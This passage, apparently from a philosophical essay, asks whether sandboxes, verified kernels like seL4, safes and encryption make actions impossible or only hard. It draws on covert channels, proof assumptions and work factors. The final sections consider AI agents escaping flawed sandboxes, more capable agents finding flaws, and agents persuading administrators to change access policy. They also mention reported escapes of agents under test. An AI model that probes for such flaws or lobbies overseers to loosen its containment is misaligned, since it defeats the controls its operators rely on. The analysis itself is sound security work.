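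Saltzer and Schroeder recommend checking every access to every object, and refusing whatever nobody has explicitly allowed. If a designer forgets to allow something that a program needs, somebody will soon complain. If the designer instead lists what is forbidden and forgets an item, the program can use it, and perhaps nobody will notice.

When we say that the program can't read location 7,200, we assume that it has no other way to get the contents, that the supervisor's code has no relevant mistakes, that the hardware works, and that somebody stored the right numbers. So what a sandbox makes impossible depends on its interface, its code, its hardware and the people who run it.

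### Lampson's confinement problem

Listing all the ways out of a sandbox is surprisingly hard. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. For example, a company might give its payroll file to a tax program rented from another firm. The program has to read the salaries to do its job, so the company can't withhold them and must instead stop the program from passing them on to that firm.

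Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could write the salaries to a file that its owner can read, or store them until the owner next runs it. Less obviously, it could hide information in the amount of the bill that the owner has to receive. It could also work harder at some moments than at others, and another program on the same computer could detect the pattern from changes in the computer's speed. Lampson calls a route like this a covert channel, because nobody intended it for sending information.

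Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves a call to the supervisor. He proposed instead that anything the program calls must be either confined too or trusted by the customer. The customer should also control what goes into the remaining channels, for instance by calculating the bill from a published price list. The supervisor can handle the changes in speed by running the program at a pace the customer specifies, though this may slow it down a lot.

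An easier option is to limit how fast information can leak. Suppose each of the 1,200 salaries in the payroll file takes up 17 bits, and the supervisor limits the leak to one bit a minute. The program then needs just over two weeks to send out the whole file, but only 17 minutes to send a single salary. Under the strict test, the program is free to leak the whole file within a month, though unfree to do so by this evening.

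Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. If he is right, "this program can't leak" usually means it can't leak through any channel somebody has thought of.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best evidence that software can make some actions impossible comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with the machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code of seL4 always follows its specification.

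Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, then proved that, under certain conditions, programs can't learn what a policy keeps from them. The kernel divides programs into partitions, and the policy determines which partitions may send information to which others. The result holds even if every program is malicious, the programs all cooperate, and whoever wrote them knows the code of the entire system. The programs may run any instructions and make any request of the kernel.

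The proof is close to what a strict theorist needs because it covers every possible sequence of instructions, whereas testers can report only that the attacks they tried have failed.

The work also uncovered channels that surprised people who had used seL4 for years. One arose because the kernel destroys an object when a program deletes the last reference to it. A program could delete its own reference to find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring whoever sets up the system to store an extra copy of each such reference where no program can delete it. The kernel then never destroys the object, so deleting a reference no longer shows whether another partition holds one.

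The proofs therefore depend on conditions outside the kernel's code. The main ones appear in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* and in the seL4 project's summary of its proofs:

| What isolation depends on | What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ways out | Leaks through memory, registers and other storage in the model | Leaks through timing |
| Code | The C code and, on some processors, the machine code | About 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code |
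| Hardware | Nothing | Whether the processor behaves as the model predicts, and whether other devices overwrite the kernel's memory |
| People | In some configurations, a program that sets up the system according to a written plan | Whether the plan gives each program the right access |

Timing is the largest gap. One program can leak information to another by changing what is in the processor's temporary storage, which affects how fast the other runs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes unfinished work to prove that seL4 can prevent such leaks. Earlier tests on Intel-type and Arm processors found some timing leaks that no operating system could stop, because the chips had no instruction for clearing the storage involved. Researchers have since built the missing features into an experimental processor. So whether these leaks are impossible can depend on which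 chip the company buys.

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a system built on a verified kernel isn't automatically isolated, because people still have to design and configure it properly. If an administrator lets the agent's partition read the payroll partition, the kernel will enforce that policy correctly, and the agent can read the salary data.

seL4's own developers report that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, though people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is what we would expect if the proofs are sound and the assumptions are the weak points.

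### A flaw that nobody has found

A sound sandbox clearly limits an agent's freedom under the strict test. If the agent has no route to the payroll server, it can't read a file stored there no matter how much time it has, whereas with enough time it could open a combination lock by trying every combination.

Now suppose the sandbox refuses every ordinary request to use the network, but a mistake in its code would let one very unusual request through. Neither the developers nor the agent knows this. The developers think they have made it impossible for the agent to use the network, but the unusual request would have worked all along. Discovering it later would not change the sandbox, so in this sense the sandbox never took the action away.

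It would be misleading to conclude that the agent is simply free to use the network. Kathy, who wrongly thinks that her shed is locked, would get out if she pushed the door. If the agent tried in the ordinary way, the sandbox would refuse, and the agent would learn nothing about the flaw. It is more like the prisoner who doesn't know the code for her keypad. (If an administrator had left the network open by accident, the agent would be in Kathy's position, since an ordinary request would succeed.)

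As with the keypad, the strict theorist's answer depends on how we describe the action. The agent can make the unusual request, but if it would never think to make it, it has no chance of reaching the network when it tries, just as in a sound sandbox.

The flaw still differs from a real wall because knowledge of it can spread. Once somebody describes the unusual request to the agent, the agent's chance of success rises from zero to nearly 100 per cent, even though nobody has changed the sandbox. Learning about bricks would not get Ruth through the doorway without tools.

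It is also hard to tell which kind of sandbox one has. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that security is a negative requirement, so a system's designers have to show that they have anticipated every threat. People rarely find flaws in normal use because they aren't trying to do what the system forbids. A sandbox may therefore run for years without incident and still be flawed.

### Minutes of resistance

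People who rate safes avoid this difficulty by stating how long a safe should resist an attack, rather than claiming that it is impossible to open. The American *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (ULSE, 2005) sorts safes into classes such as TL-15 and TRTL-30. According to Safes and More, a retailer, the letters show what kind of attack the safe should resist and the number shows for how many minutes. A TL-15 safe should withstand common hand and power tools for at least fifteen minutes, and a TRTL-30 safe should withstand tools and cutting torches for thirty.

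The US government rates its security cabinets in a similar way. NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, says a Class 5 cabinet resists 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, 30 man-minutes of covert entry and 10 man-minutes of forced entry. A burglar who doesn't mind leaving damage therefore needs the least time. Class 6 cabinets have the same ratings for surreptitious and covert entry but don't have to resist forced entry.

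These ratings suit a graded account well because they measure how much harder the cabinet makes it to read the documents inside, without our needing to know how much the burglar minds the work. They are also useful in practice. For example, if a guard passes every eight minutes, a cabinet that resists force for ten minutes should be enough.

Saltzer and Schroeder call the computer version of this idea the work factor, which is how much work it takes to get past a protection. They recommend comparing it with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who types one every five seconds would need more than 26 days without a break to try them all. A computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker's speed as well as the password.

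A graded theorist often can't rate sandboxes the same way, for example by saying that one resists a typical agent for 200 hours. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why. If the sandbox works as designed, a systematic attack on it may be "logically impossible", so there is no attack time to measure. The attacker can only wait for the hardware to fail or look for a mistake in the code, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take.

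Even if we had a number for a sandbox's work factor, it might not stay accurate, because most of the work of breaking a flawed sandbox is finding the flaw, and that has to be done only once. The first agent to find a flaw might need a month, but the next could use it in a second if it knew what to do. By contrast, each new burglar who attacks a Class 5 cabinet with force needs about ten minutes, however many people have opened one before.

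Saltzer and Schroeder also consider relying on evidence of a break-in instead of preventing one. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy cabinet doesn't keep a thief out, but it forces him to damage the cabinet, so the owner will know. They note that this works less well on computers, because a clever attacker can often undo the damage and alter the records. The log in the payroll example limits what an agent can do afterwards only if the agent can't edit it.

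### A key too long to guess

The company could let the agent copy an encrypted version of the payroll file instead of keeping the agent away from the file. Whether the agent can then read the salaries depends on the type of secrecy the encryption provides.

Suppose a manager wants to send a colleague an employee's pay grade, which is a digit from 0 to 9. She and the colleague have agreed on a random secret digit, which they will use only once. She adds it to the grade and drops any tens, so if the grade is 4 and the secret digit is 9, she sends a 3. An eavesdropper who tries all ten possible secret digits gets all ten grades and can't tell which is right.

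In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon described a cipher as having perfect secrecy if intercepting an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no new evidence about what it says. He assumed that the eavesdropper has unlimited time and manpower, so the result doesn't depend on the eavesdropper's abilities. But perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so it is inconvenient for large files.

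Even with perfect secrecy, the eavesdropper can guess the right grade one time in ten if all the grades are equally common, but he can't use the message to find out what it is. The strict test has to be about finding out the grade, since nothing could stop him from guessing it.

Most encryption relies on a key shorter than the message. Suppose the company encrypts the payroll file with a 128-bit key. Only one key is likely to decrypt the file into sensible names and salaries, so someone who tried every key would recognise the right one. The file is secret only because the search takes so long. Shannon called this practical secrecy. Stinson's *Cryptography* (1995) describes a similar idea, computational security, which depends on how much work the best method of breaking a system would take.

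There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible 128-bit keys. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years, several hundred million times the age of the universe.

On a plain reading of the test, a strict theorist can't say that it is impossible for the agent to read the encrypted file, because the first guess might be right, as with Ruth's combination lock. But hardly anyone would say that the agent is free to read the file this afternoon.

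Carter and Kramer's use of probability gives a more sensible answer. If the agent guesses for a year, its chance of success is about one in 10<sup>19</sup>, so the key takes away almost all of its freedom to read the file within that time. A strict theorist might as well call this impossible. If she insisted on a chance of exactly zero, even the verified kernel would fail her test, since a cosmic ray could change the computer's memory at the wrong moment. The seL4 project says that there are "no absolute guarantees about the physical world", which is also true of brick walls.

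However, the figure of 10<sup>19</sup> years assumes that the agent can only try one key after another. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use can't be broken faster. If a mathematician found a method that took 2<sup>60</sup> steps, a computer performing a trillion steps a second would need less than a fortnight. Like the flawed sandbox, the encrypted file would have had a weakness all along. This can't happen with perfect secrecy, so long as the key stays secret, because the encrypted message contains nothing that a better method could use.

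The difference between the pay grade and the payroll file is in what we know about them, not in the gap between zero and one in 10<sup>19</sup>. We know that no method works for the grade, but for the file we know only that the methods people have found would take too long.

### One sandbox, two agents

Suppose a company runs an AI agent for a day in a sandbox with one flaw, and the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding it. A year later the company replaces the agent with a more capable one, which finds the flaw half the time. By the probability measure, the sandbox took away nearly all of the older agent's freedom to get out within a day, but it takes away only half of the newer agent's. Under a graded account, getting out has become much easier. On both accounts the restriction has weakened, although the sandbox hasn't changed.

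The claim "This sandbox restricts agents" is therefore incomplete in the way MacCallum noticed claims about freedom can be. We have to say which agent it restricts, from doing what, and by when. The same is true of a two-metre wall, but people's climbing ability doesn't double from one year to the next, so we can usually leave out the climber.

The omission matters most when the company interprets its tests. If it had run the older agent a thousand times, it would have had about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no escapes. That result would have been good evidence about the older agent but very little about its successor. In 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached external computer systems.

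A sandbox can also fail to restrict an agent because the agent isn't capable enough. Suppose a program can add up salaries but has no code for using a network. Putting it in a sandbox without a network connection doesn't change what it can do. On Kramer's definition, the program isn't unfree to use the network, because it couldn't have used it anyway. So a flawed sandbox restricts only agents that are capable enough to do something outside it but not capable enough to find the flaw.

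If the sandbox is sound, it holds however capable the agent is. A more capable agent is better at choosing which instructions to run, but that doesn't help if none of them can get it out. So Murray and colleagues didn't need to estimate how clever the attacker was. But their result doesn't cover timing, faulty hardware or a badly designed policy, and a more capable agent may be better at exploiting all of these, or at persuading an administrator to change the policy.
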